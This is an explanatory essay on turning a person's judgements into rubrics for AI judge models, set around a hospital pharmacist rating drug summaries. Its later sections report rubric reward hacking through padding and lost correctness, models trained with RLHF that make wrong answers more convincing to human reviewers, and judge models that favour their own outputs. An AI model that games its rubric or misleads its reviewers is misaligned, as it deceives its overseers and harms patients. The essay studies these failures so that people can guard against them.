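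How consistently she repeats her own verdicts limits how well any stated criteria can match them. In the small study of repeated verdicts, even a perfect account of people's preferences would have matched at most 80% of their individual verdicts, so a 75% match may be close to the best possible.

Her rubric predicted seven more verdicts correctly than the judge model did with no rubric, but that is weak evidence that the rubric helps. Both were tested on the same 100 pairs, so only the pairs where one was right and the other wrong can show which predicts better. Suppose there were 25 such pairs, and the rubric was right on 16. If the interview had added nothing, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 23% of the time. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the 95% interval for the rubric's advantage would run from about 2 to 12 percentage points. To test the interview procedure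 rather than one person's rubric, a hospital can spread those 400 verdicts over 20 pharmacists.

A baseline that skips the interview and always guesses the most common answer to each question can be hard to beat. Li and colleagues report that participants' answers to the test questions had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, so this baseline would have been right between 62% and 77% of the time, depending on how the disagreement was spread over the questions.

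Counting correct predictions also ignores how far apart the two outputs are. When Chen and colleagues predicted people's ratings of AI responses, fitting weights to each person's other conversations made the predicted ratings more accurate but didn't improve the ranking of the responses. A hospital needs accurate ratings if it accepts every summary above a fixed score, but only needs the correct ranking if it picks the best of several summaries.

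### Why a good score doesn't confirm the reasons

In a hypothetical set of pairs, the more accurate summary is also the neater one 90% of the time. The rubric's only item is accuracy. The pharmacist's verdicts follow her real criterion, whatever it is, 80% of the time. The table shows how often the rubric would predict her verdict.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs in which the neater summary is less accurate |
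|---|---|---|
| She judges by accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| She judges by layout | 74% | 20% |

A test on 100 ordinary pairs can't reliably distinguish 80% agreement from 74%. Twenty pairs in which the more accurate summary has the worse layout would show more clearly which feature she judges by. The rubric should predict about 16 of her choices if she judges by accuracy, and about four if she judges by layout. Few such pairs will turn up by chance, so someone has to make them. The cleanest method is to change one feature and leave the rest of the text alone, for instance by showing her the same summary with and without headings. Even then, she may like headings only because they make the warnings easier to find.

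The judge model can also match the pharmacist's verdicts without relying on her rubric. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which human and model judges shared the same biases. If the pharmacist and the judge model both favour longer texts, they will often agree whatever the rubric contains. Giving the judge model another pharmacist's rubric helps to detect this, because its predictions would hardly get worse if they depended on a shared bias.

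### Inferring criteria from verdicts

An analyst can instead infer the criteria from the verdicts. The traditional method is regression, which takes a set of verdicts, along with measured features of each output such as its length, and finds the feature weights that best reproduce the verdicts.

Chen and colleagues used regression on the PRISM ratings. The model that wrote a response and the response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Adding twelve text features raised this to 25.6%. Besides the preference for length, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in refusals and disclaimers was associated with ratings 2.14 points lower, and the same increase in similarity to the user's prompt with ratings 3.69 points higher. They then used the regression weights to predict preferences in later turns, where people compared two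 responses from the same model. The predictions were correct for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This was a hard test because two responses from one model tend to be alike, but the result also suggests that the features missed most of what people were reacting to.

Missing features can even reverse the sign of a weight. Let the pharmacist give each summary a mark out of 100. Every extra page costs a summary 2 points, and every side effect it covers earns 3. If each extra page typically covers two more side effects, a regression that includes length but not side effects will estimate the value of a page as

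$$-2 + 3 \times 2 = +4$$

The analyst would conclude that she likes long summaries, when she only tolerates them for their completeness. A rubric based on that conclusion would reward padding.

Regression also needs many verdicts from each person. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants in how much they valued length. On their scale, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses. But the researchers could not identify these people from the data. When they estimated the weights separately from two random halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.02. The median participant had only six conversations, whereas each decider in Morris and colleagues' study made 100 choices.

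#### Letting a language model propose the criteria

Regression can only weigh features that the analyst thought to measure. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the list of features instead. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and a model judges outputs by them. The inverse method starts with pairs of outputs in which the preferred one is marked, and produces a short list of principles in plain language.

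A language model proposes principles that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The system groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the system keeps those that give the right answer most often. A judge model uses the principles it kept to predict verdicts.

For their main test with human verdicts, Findeis and colleagues wrote the list from 65 pairs and tested it on another 65. GPT-4o predicted the verdicts about as well with the list as without it, presumably because its judgements already matched most people's preferences. So they reversed every verdict to create a judge with unusual taste. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the verdicts without a list and 66% with one. In a larger version, with 324 pairs in each half, the figures were 34% and 61%. A short list can evidently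 convey preferences that a model would not have predicted on its own.

Their evidence about individuals is much weaker. They wrote lists for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The users had cast only nine and twelve votes, too few to set any aside for testing. Each list improved predictions only for its own user, but those predictions were of the same votes used to write the list. An irrelevant principle has a 9% chance of matching at least seven of nine votes, so among 50 irrelevant candidates, four or five would look convincing on average.

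The system also drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, because very specific principles may not generalise. This is sensible for summarising someone's general taste, but it could be dangerous for the pharmacist. If wrong doses occur in 3% of her pairs, the system would drop correct dosing, the one criterion she never compromises on.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show whether the original judges used any of the principles, and that several different lists of principles may fit the same verdicts equally well. One principle they tested, to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", matched the judges' choice in 57.7% of the PRISM comparisons to which it applied. Hardly anyone would endorse that principle or knowingly follow it. The longer responses may have contained more of what people wanted.

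#### Finding the differences before looking at the verdicts

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first identify how the two outputs in each pair differ, then test which differences are associated with winning. Earlier methods combined these two steps. The input is again a set of pairs and verdicts. They turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other in each pair, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small neural network learns 32 features and describes each pair using about four of them. A language model looks at pairs with a high value on a feature and describes the feature in words, and a second model checks the description on other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays the same.

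The output is a list of features, each with a description and its effect. In PRISM, refusing to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 14 points, but stating a definite opinion also lowered it, by 8. People seem to have wanted the model to engage with the topic without taking sides. Over seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance, which is reasonable given that people can read the result.

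Movva and colleagues also checked their features against the written explanations that some annotators gave for their choices in Community Alignment, one of the seven datasets. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features on which the responses differed most clearly, compared with 33.3% for four other features picked at random. So people often name a real difference between the responses. But the check doesn't show that this difference determined their choice. A shopper in the stockings experiment might also have passed it if the stockings had differed slightly.

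A correlation can mislead about why annotators prefer a response. In the same dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the annotators were apparently penalising irrelevance. Dislike of environmentalism was an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these judgements might learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

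This method would be poor at finding the pharmacist's most important criterion. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, partly because the numbers that represent a text are unlikely to capture whether it is correct. Two summaries that differ only in the dose would be represented by almost the same numbers. If she rejected the summaries with the wrong dose, the system would attribute her rejections to some other difference that happened to accompany the errors.

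#### Learning the rule that combines the criteria

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, take the list of criteria as given and try to recover how people combine them. They learn a function that turns marks on the separate criteria into an overall mark, using evaluations in which people gave both. They assume only that a higher mark on one criterion never lowers the overall mark, so the function can include vetoes, thresholds and interactions.

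For example, the pharmacist might give each summary the lower of its marks for accuracy and clarity. In her pile, accuracy is always 8 or more and clarity runs from 2 to 8, so the overall mark always equals the clarity mark. A regression would therefore give clarity all the weight. If a new model then wrote a summary that earned 9 for clarity and 3 for accuracy, the regression would predict an overall mark of 9, but she would give it 3.

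No method could learn her rule from that first pile, because accuracy never limited a summary's rating. With a more varied pile, Kitch and Shah's method could learn the rule, but a weighted sum still couldn't. They prove that for some rules of this general kind, the best weighted sum predicts about as badly as random guessing, and that with an unbalanced sample it can rank the less important criterion first. They also cite interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 people used thresholds or other rules that no weighted sum can express.

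Kitch and Shah's algorithm fits a flexible function but penalises it for departing from a weighted sum, and it sets the penalty by testing on data left out of the fit. If a weighted sum is right, the algorithm loses little accuracy by allowing for other functions. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, it reduced the avoidable part of the error by as much as 69% compared with a weighted sum. This improvement was small compared with the noise in the ratings, so the algorithm is more useful for understanding how people combine criteria than for predicting a person's next rating. In reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, the mark for a paper's contribution predicted the overall mark far better than the marks for soundness or presentation. Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers combined their marks in the same way, though this estimate relies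 on a simplified model of how the conference decides.

The separate marks are themselves judgements, so they may correlate with the overall score without causing it. A reviewer who finds a paper exciting may raise its mark for contribution to justify the overall score. The function would then describe how reviewers fill in the form rather than how they reach the overall score. The assumption that more is never worse also fails for a criterion like length if the pharmacist dislikes both half a page and five pages. The interviewer would have to redefine that criterion, perhaps as "about the right length".

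### What people overstate and what they leave out

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) allows a direct comparison. Participants filled in a survey about what they wanted from AI models before they rated any responses, and after each conversation they said how much each quality had mattered in their choice. Chen and colleagues report the average scores for these qualities, on scales that run to 100.

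| Quality | Importance in the survey | Importance given for actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

Six of the seven qualities mattered less in actual choices than people had said in advance, with the largest drops for viewpoints and factuality. Only "reflects my values" mattered more. But PRISM asked for conversations about values or controversial topics, which made up about 61% of the total, so the topics may explain the rise. Participants could also mark a quality as not applicable, which removes some of the cases in which it mattered least. Both columns are self-reports, so the table shows that people contradicted themselves but not which answer was more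 accurate.

People gave safety 80.5 in the survey, but cautions and caveats in a response had practically no association with its rating. Participants didn't see responses with more cautions as any safer, so the count of cautions was a bad measure of what they meant by safety. The result therefore doesn't show that people overstate how much they care about it.

Chen and colleagues first tested whether people who considered a quality more important also gave more weight to a text feature chosen to represent it. On average, one standard deviation of extra importance raised the weight by 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of each model, the average effect rose to 0.93 points. For instance, people who prized creativity tended to prefer models that other people found creative. The effect vanished when the researchers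 deliberately mismatched the qualities. So the survey answers did contain information about what people reward, which the text features did not capture. This evidence is limited because opinions of the 21 models were highly correlated across qualities and came only from responses that people had chosen.

Length is the clearest omission, though the survey never asked about length, formatting or refusals. In participants' written feedback, simple text rules detected at least one request for longer answers from 24% of participants, at least one for shorter answers from 7%, and a mention of formatting from 12%. The true figures are higher, because the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while survey priorities didn't predict this weight. An interviewer who wants to know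 about length should therefore ask about it directly rather than try to infer it from how someone ranks helpfulness against creativity.

The preference for longer responses also comes from a narrow range of lengths. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, the original researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words. A preference for 70 words over 40 is weak evidence about whether a patient summary should run to three pages.

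In PRISM, people's survey answers and written feedback did little to help predict their ratings. A model fitted to everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding a person's survey answers made no detectable improvement in any of the four ways Chen and colleagues tried. Adding the person's written feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11. PRISM-X invited 530 of the participants back two years later and, by Chen and colleagues' account, found only marginal gains from training a model on an individual's own preferences. They also describe LiteraryTaste, a study in which 60 readers each chose between 100 pairs of creative texts and their stated tastes were of limited use in modelling those choices.

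The best-supported finding is that people leave out concrete features such as length when asked abstract questions. The evidence does not establish which criteria people overstate. Participants answered a short survey with fixed questions rather than an interview that followed up on their answers. The models date from 2023, and the study could not vary one feature at a time.

### Which side to believe

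If a hospital pharmacist says that brevity matters but keeps choosing the longer summary, the hospital has to decide whether its rubric should reflect the stated preference or the actual choices.

There is a good case for following a person's verdicts over her stated criteria. To reach a verdict she has to accept a trade-off, whereas she can say that something matters without giving anything up. Her verdicts also reflect expertise that she can't put into words. And a stated rule is only as good as the cases she had in mind when she stated it, as with the email rule that left out .edu addresses.

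But verdicts also reflect haste, habit and momentary appeal. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest preference in the LMArena data was against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. They reversed up to 1,000 of these verdicts and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores held steady. However, the researchers overruled the voters without asking whether they stood by their choices. The result therefore supports correcting verdicts by some standard, but doesn't show that the voters shared that standard.

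The case for reflection is that people can reject a habit once they notice it. A pharmacist who learns that she has been rewarding length may be annoyed with herself, and she is unlikely to want the hospital to automate the mistake. But reflection has its own problems. In the poster study, people who reasoned about their choice ended up less happy with it. People who reflect may also give the answer that sounds respectable, especially if an employer will read it. It is also unclear when to stop, because the pharmacist may think differently after an hour, a week or a conversation with a patient.

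Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the right standard depends on the AI's role. If the pharmacist wants an assistant to pick articles for her to read on the train, her actual choices seem a fine guide, since bad picks affect only her. If a judge model screens summaries for the whole hospital, her taste for length also affects patients. Even her considered opinion might not be enough in that case. The hospital could reasonably require every summary to state the dose, whether or not she endorses the rule, because telling patients the dose is part of a summary's purpose.

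This view explains why neither side of the argument is right in every case, and it seems right for tools with a clear job, but it leaves open who defines that job. Patients, pharmacists and managers may want different things from the same summary, so the hospital would need to ask more people and find a way to reconcile their answers. A general assistant that gives advice about both what to read on the train and drug doses would also have to recognise which role applies at any moment.

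### An interview that aims at endorsed criteria

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built an interview to find criteria that people endorse. They recruited 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

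A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked participants what an AI system should consider when answering. Many began with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot would ask what good the rule was meant to protect, for a time when the person had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. From the answers, it listed what the person attends to when choosing and checked that these things were more than means to an end. The researchers illustrate the difference with someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend. The restaurant has to be open, but what the person cares about is whether it allows for an intimate conversation. The chatbot put the result on a "values card" with a title and a short summary, which the participant could edit until it seemed right.

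Next, participants compared cards by reading short stories, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers count a person as wiser if the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that situation, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with something else. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the system drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. These arrows form the moral graph. The researchers then used PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, to find the best value for a situation. It gives a value more credit if the values it improves on had themselves improved on others.

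The process took a median of 15 minutes. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1%) felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. Contradictions were rare, and the graph had only one small loop. In the abortion case, a value called "Informed Autonomy", from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose to the top as more people took part. A simple vote count would have moved it slightly down.

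Klingefjord and colleagues seek endorsed criteria for two reasons. People's preferences depend on the options they currently know about, so they may drop those preferences as they learn more. People's values also change as they discover what matters to them, and an average of their present opinions would leave out what they learn. The researchers add that people affected by an AI system should be able to recognise and endorse the values that guide it.

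The high approval is evidence that people were willing to endorse their cards, but it doesn't show that they use them to make choices or would still endorse them a month later. The stories are a bigger worry. The prompts told GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging a one-sided argument. The researchers acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. A fairer test would give half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If most of that group also called the move a gain, the arrows would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

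The cards may also be less specific than they look. When participants chose which cards would be wise to apply to their own question, they picked cards written for it 38.2% of the time and those written for the other two questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise. It could equally mean that the cards are so general that they fit advice about an abortion as well as a question about weapons. However, the system had preselected cards close to each person's own value, which would narrow any difference between the two rates.

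The questions are probably the most useful part for the pharmacist. Asking her "What do you look for when a summary has to give a patient frightening news?" should reveal more than asking "How important is tone?" But she would still have to judge some summaries, because the hospital can't tell from a card about honest reassurance which of two paragraphs achieves it.

### Letting the person settle each conflict

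The hospital can show her where her verdicts and her stated criteria disagree and ask her about it, rather than choosing one over the other once and for all. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a similar study. Participants chatted with an AI system, which then assessed their values. Where the assessment differed from the participants' own reports, the researchers asked whether it had revealed a blind spot or the AI was wrong about them. The possibility that the AI is wrong needs to stay open, because any criterion it infers may be a mere correlation.

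With the pharmacist, the interviewer would start with conflicts that survive a repeat. If she gives the opposite verdict the second time, there may be nothing to explain. For each remaining conflict, it shows her both summaries, her verdict and the criterion that points the other way, and asks which she would change. It should tell her that changing neither is acceptable. The record might look like this:

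| Conflict | What she revises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She wants brevity but chose three pages over an equally complete single page | The verdict | "It only looked more thorough" |
| She forbids technical terms but chose a summary that used and explained "anaphylaxis" | The stated criterion | Technical terms are fine if the text explains them |
| Her verdicts suggest that she likes headings, and she denies it | The inferred criterion | Patients must be able to find the warnings quickly |
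| She wants a reassuring tone but chose a blunt warning | Neither yet | A person decides these cases for now |

After each revision, the interviewer shows the participant a new pair of outputs that the revised criterion should decide between. If she has just said that technical terms are acceptable when explained, the pair can include a summary with ten of them, each carefully explained. She may find that the revised criterion is too permissive. Testing each revision also makes it harder for her to agree to one just to end the conversation.

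How the interviewer presents a conflict can determine how the person resolves it. Someone who sees her own rule first may change her verdict to look consistent, while someone who sees her verdict first may defend it. The interviewer should vary the order at random. If she revises the verdict in 70% of conflicts when the rule comes first and in 30% when the verdict comes first, her answers depend heavily on the order, and the hospital shouldn't treat them as her considered view. The interviewer can also ask about a few conflicts again some weeks later, without reminding her how she resolved them.

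The record should keep the original verdicts and criteria alongside the revisions, because they have different uses. A tool that predicts her choices should learn from the original verdicts, including the ones she now regrets. A judge model that screens summaries for patients should use the rubric she endorsed, within whatever limits the hospital sets. That rubric is meant to disagree with some of her quick verdicts, so the hospital should test it on new summaries that she has had time to check against the trial reports.

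## When elicited criteria mislead oversight

A rubric can predict the pharmacist's held-out judgements well and still fail once the hospital relies on it. That test uses summaries like the ones in her pile. A model trained on the rubric will start to write different summaries, which score well but may have faults that none in her pile had. If a judge model uses the rubric to screen summaries, people may never look at the ones it passes.

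### A criterion nobody mentioned

The pharmacist would reject any summary that left out the side effects. But every summary she has seen reports them, so she doesn't think to mention this requirement, and no one can infer it from her verdicts. The rubric therefore omits it, yet predicts her verdicts on these summaries as well as a rubric that included it.

Now let the hospital have a model write ten drafts of each summary and publish the one with the highest rubric score. Across drafts, the score has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality. Its correlation with how fully a draft reports side effects is −0.3, because side effects take up space and make the text harder to read. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the relationships are linear, choosing by score shifts every other feature by that amount times its correlation with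 the score:

$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = 0.8 \times 1.54 = 1.23 \qquad \Delta_{\text{side effects}} = -0.3 \times 1.54 = -0.46$$

Average quality rises a lot, so the procedure looks successful. But suppose 5% of all drafts say so little about side effects that a patient could miss a serious one. About 11% of the drafts the hospital publishes would then have this flaw, rising to about 24% if it picked the best of 1,000 drafts instead.

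Real training can do worse than the linear case, in which true quality always rises with the score. Training leads the model to write texts it would hardly ever have written before, and a correlation measured on the old drafts may not hold for them. In an invented example, a summary earns one rubric point for each topic it mentions. The first six topics each add a point of quality, and every further topic takes away half a point because patients stop reading. The original drafts mention three to six topics, so their score and quality are equal. After training, the model mentions 15 topics, which raises the score to 15 but lowers quality to 1.5, half that of an original draft with three topics.

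Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar split in practice. They trained a small language model (7 billion parameters) on medical questions, each with its own rubric. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The table shows how their ratings changed without the rubrics.

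| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 12,956 rubric items by what they reward. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the judge to verify a claim, or the answer to avoid something, carried only 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of item, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. This fits the idea that the model learned to add material because the rubrics gave little weight to errors and padding, but the evidence is only correlational. Language models also made all the judgements, and none of the rubrics came from interviews. A pharmacist who explains why she rejected certain summaries might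 supply more items about faults, but only those she has seen.

The damage from training on a rubric varies by domain. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the loss on criteria outside the reward was largest in medicine (28.9 points) and smaller in science (11.2) and dialogue (7.1). In writing, the trained model gained 16.0 points, and judges who saw no rubric nearly always preferred it. The paper leaves open why writing improved.

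A developer can look for missing items before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a test in which researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points out of 100, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. The developers could therefore have known before training that the reward hardly depended on the most important advice.

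The hospital can do the same with a good summary by deleting one part at a time. If deleting the side effects hardly changes the score, the rubric probably lacks an item for them. The interviewer can then show the edited summary to the pharmacist, who will presumably name the missing criterion at once.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the criteria at random in each training step. This makes it harder for the model to exploit any particular criterion, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

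The deletion test has limits too. Someone has to think of deleting the side effects, and the test only finds things a good summary contains. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that one can list the facts an answer should include, but hardly all the ways it can be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

The hospital also can't count on the model to meet requirements that nobody stated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. For instance, a user who asks an AI agent to delete old documents doesn't want to lose files that have no backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The researchers had discarded tasks that all the leading models passed, so this figure probably understates how often models would succeed in ordinary use. Newer models may also do better.

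### Criteria the person cannot check

When the pharmacist has no time to check a summary's figures, her verdict depends on whether the summary looks accurate. A system trained on her verdicts is rewarded as much for making a wrong summary look right as for correcting it.

Suppose 80% of a model's summaries are correct both before and after training, and a reviewer approves 95% of the correct ones each time. But training makes the wrong ones more convincing, so the share of them she approves rises from 30% to 48%.

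| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct summaries | 80% | 80% |
| Summaries she approves | 82% | 86% |
| Wrong summaries among those she approves | 7% | 11% |

The hospital sees her approval go up and concludes that the model has improved. In fact, its patients now receive more summaries with errors.

In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with RLHF to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them, including many more wrong ones.

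| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These results are now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to go wrong. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. The table still describes how people judged the outputs of those models, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces models like them.

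In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score averages the reader's success over right and wrong answers, and over cases that are easy or hard to judge without the explanation. A reader who accepts everything therefore scores 0.5, the same as guessing, even if the model is usually right.

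As two small models went through the stages of their training, their accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but the score hardly changed. In one model, the last stages made errors harder to catch. Before that model was trained on preferences, readers given an explanation caught 71.7% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that they had misjudged without one. After that training, they caught 60.2%. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, and most of the difference came from wrong answers.

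Most of the readers in this study were language models. In a check with 19 students, the models' verdicts on answers with explanations agreed moderately well with the students'. The comparison between models is also weakened because a strong model's remaining mistakes are probably on hard questions, where any reader would struggle, and the score adjusts for this only roughly. The results suggest that errors don't become easier to spot as models improve, but they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from more convincing explanations.

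One remedy is to have experts judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that people without specialist knowledge can't reliably say whether health advice is appropriate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers tended to value dense text and many references, even when the references weren't credible or relevant. But the pharmacist is already an expert. She lacks time and the trial report, so a tool that put each figure in the summary beside the matching line of the report would probably help her more than a second pharmacist who had only three minutes.

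Zhu and colleagues' results support giving readers evidence of this kind. Results from outside the explanation helped readers catch errors. These came from fact-checking for factual questions, and from comparing the answer with the model's other attempts for maths. Rewriting the explanation in another style didn't help, and neither did stating the model's confidence more accurately.

Tools work best for claims that have a source. The pharmacist can't look up in the trial report whether a summary leaves patients with the wrong overall impression. A tool that argues for a verdict instead of showing evidence could make judgments worse, since earlier studies that Zhu and colleagues cite found that AI explanations made people agree more with an answer whether or not it was correct. The rubric should also record what someone can check. For example, the hospital can promise that "the dose matches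 the trial report" if the judge has the report, but "the summary is accurate" may only mean that nobody noticed an error.

### When the models share a blind spot

A hospital may well use one company's models to interview the pharmacist, write the summaries and judge them. If those models tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the interviewer may not ask about it, the writer may make it and the judge may miss it.

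Having several checks therefore gives less protection than it seems to. If each of two judges misses an error with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each judge misses a fraction $p = 0.2$ of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. If they always miss the same errors, the second judge catches none that the first missed.

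Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judge models are too lenient with their own outputs when they use a rubric. Twelve models each answered the same tasks and judged all the answers, one yes/no item at a time. In one set of tasks, the items were tests that a program had to pass, so the researchers knew the right verdict. They measured how often each judge marked failed items as passed, then divided that error rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

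| Judge | Programs | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.12 |

On the programs, eight of the twelve judges clearly favoured their own outputs, even though passing a test is not a matter of taste. GPT-5 judged 97% of all items correctly, so its ratio of 20 is probably a modest error rate divided by a very small one. Strong models' errors may also be harder to spot, but GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 among outputs of similar difficulty. On a third set of tasks, which tested simple instructions such as "no commas", nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so.

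Medical answers have no such tests, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models as the standard. By that standard, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. The Llama models did not strongly favor their own answers. The bias was stronger for items about communication and emergency referrals than for items about accuracy, so an item such as "doesn't alarm the patient" would deserve more suspicion than one about the dose.

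The study didn't include interviewers, but it seems plausible that a model that overlooks a fault when judging will also fail to ask about it. In *RubricBench*, the models' own rubrics missed many items that people considered essential. An interviewer can also bring its own preferences into the rubric by suggesting criteria.

One precaution is to use models from different companies for interviewing, writing and judging. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Leaving out items on which the judges often disagreed also reduced it. But the judges may disagree about an item because it is difficult and important, so the hospital should ask the pharmacist about it before leaving it out.

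The quality of the judge also matters. At several points in training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which a model had just started to earn credit and measured how often all three leading models rejected that credit. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge's own scores kept rising until the end of training, but the medical model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Rubric Dropout* similarly compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family.

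But a panel of models can agree and still be wrong. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), leading models compared the same pairs of answers as clinical specialists. They generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best, but ranked the others quite differently. The two best-aligned judges had average correlations of only 0.47 and 0.27 with the specialists, and the model judges generally reported more lopsided results. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave AI-written answers in a Polish legal examination higher marks than the human examiners did. It roughly agreed with them about style but overlooked many of the legal weaknesses they had found. GPT-4o is old by now, but comparing it with the examiners exposed a problem that comparing several such models with each other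 might have missed. The hospital therefore needs some verdicts from people who haven't seen a model's judgment.

### When the outputs change after the interview

Suppose a hospital's rubric for summaries gives 50% of the weight to the right dose, 40% to side effects and 10% to headings. At the time of the interview, the hospital's model often got the dose and side effects wrong. Its successor nearly always gets both right, so headings now decide almost every comparison between two drafts, even though they still carry only 10% of the weight.

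New outputs can also raise questions that the elicitation didn't cover. If the next model lets patients reply to a summary, some may say they want to stop taking the drug. The pharmacist surely has views on how the model should respond, but her rubric doesn't include them.

When a developer trains a model on the rubric, its outputs can get worse within hours. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that models retrained with the weighted-sum reward fell from 55.8 to 35.9 on the physicians' criteria in the first 50 of 300 training steps, and ended at 23.8. A yearly interview would come far too late to catch such a decline, so the developer should have people judge outputs early in training and again at intervals.

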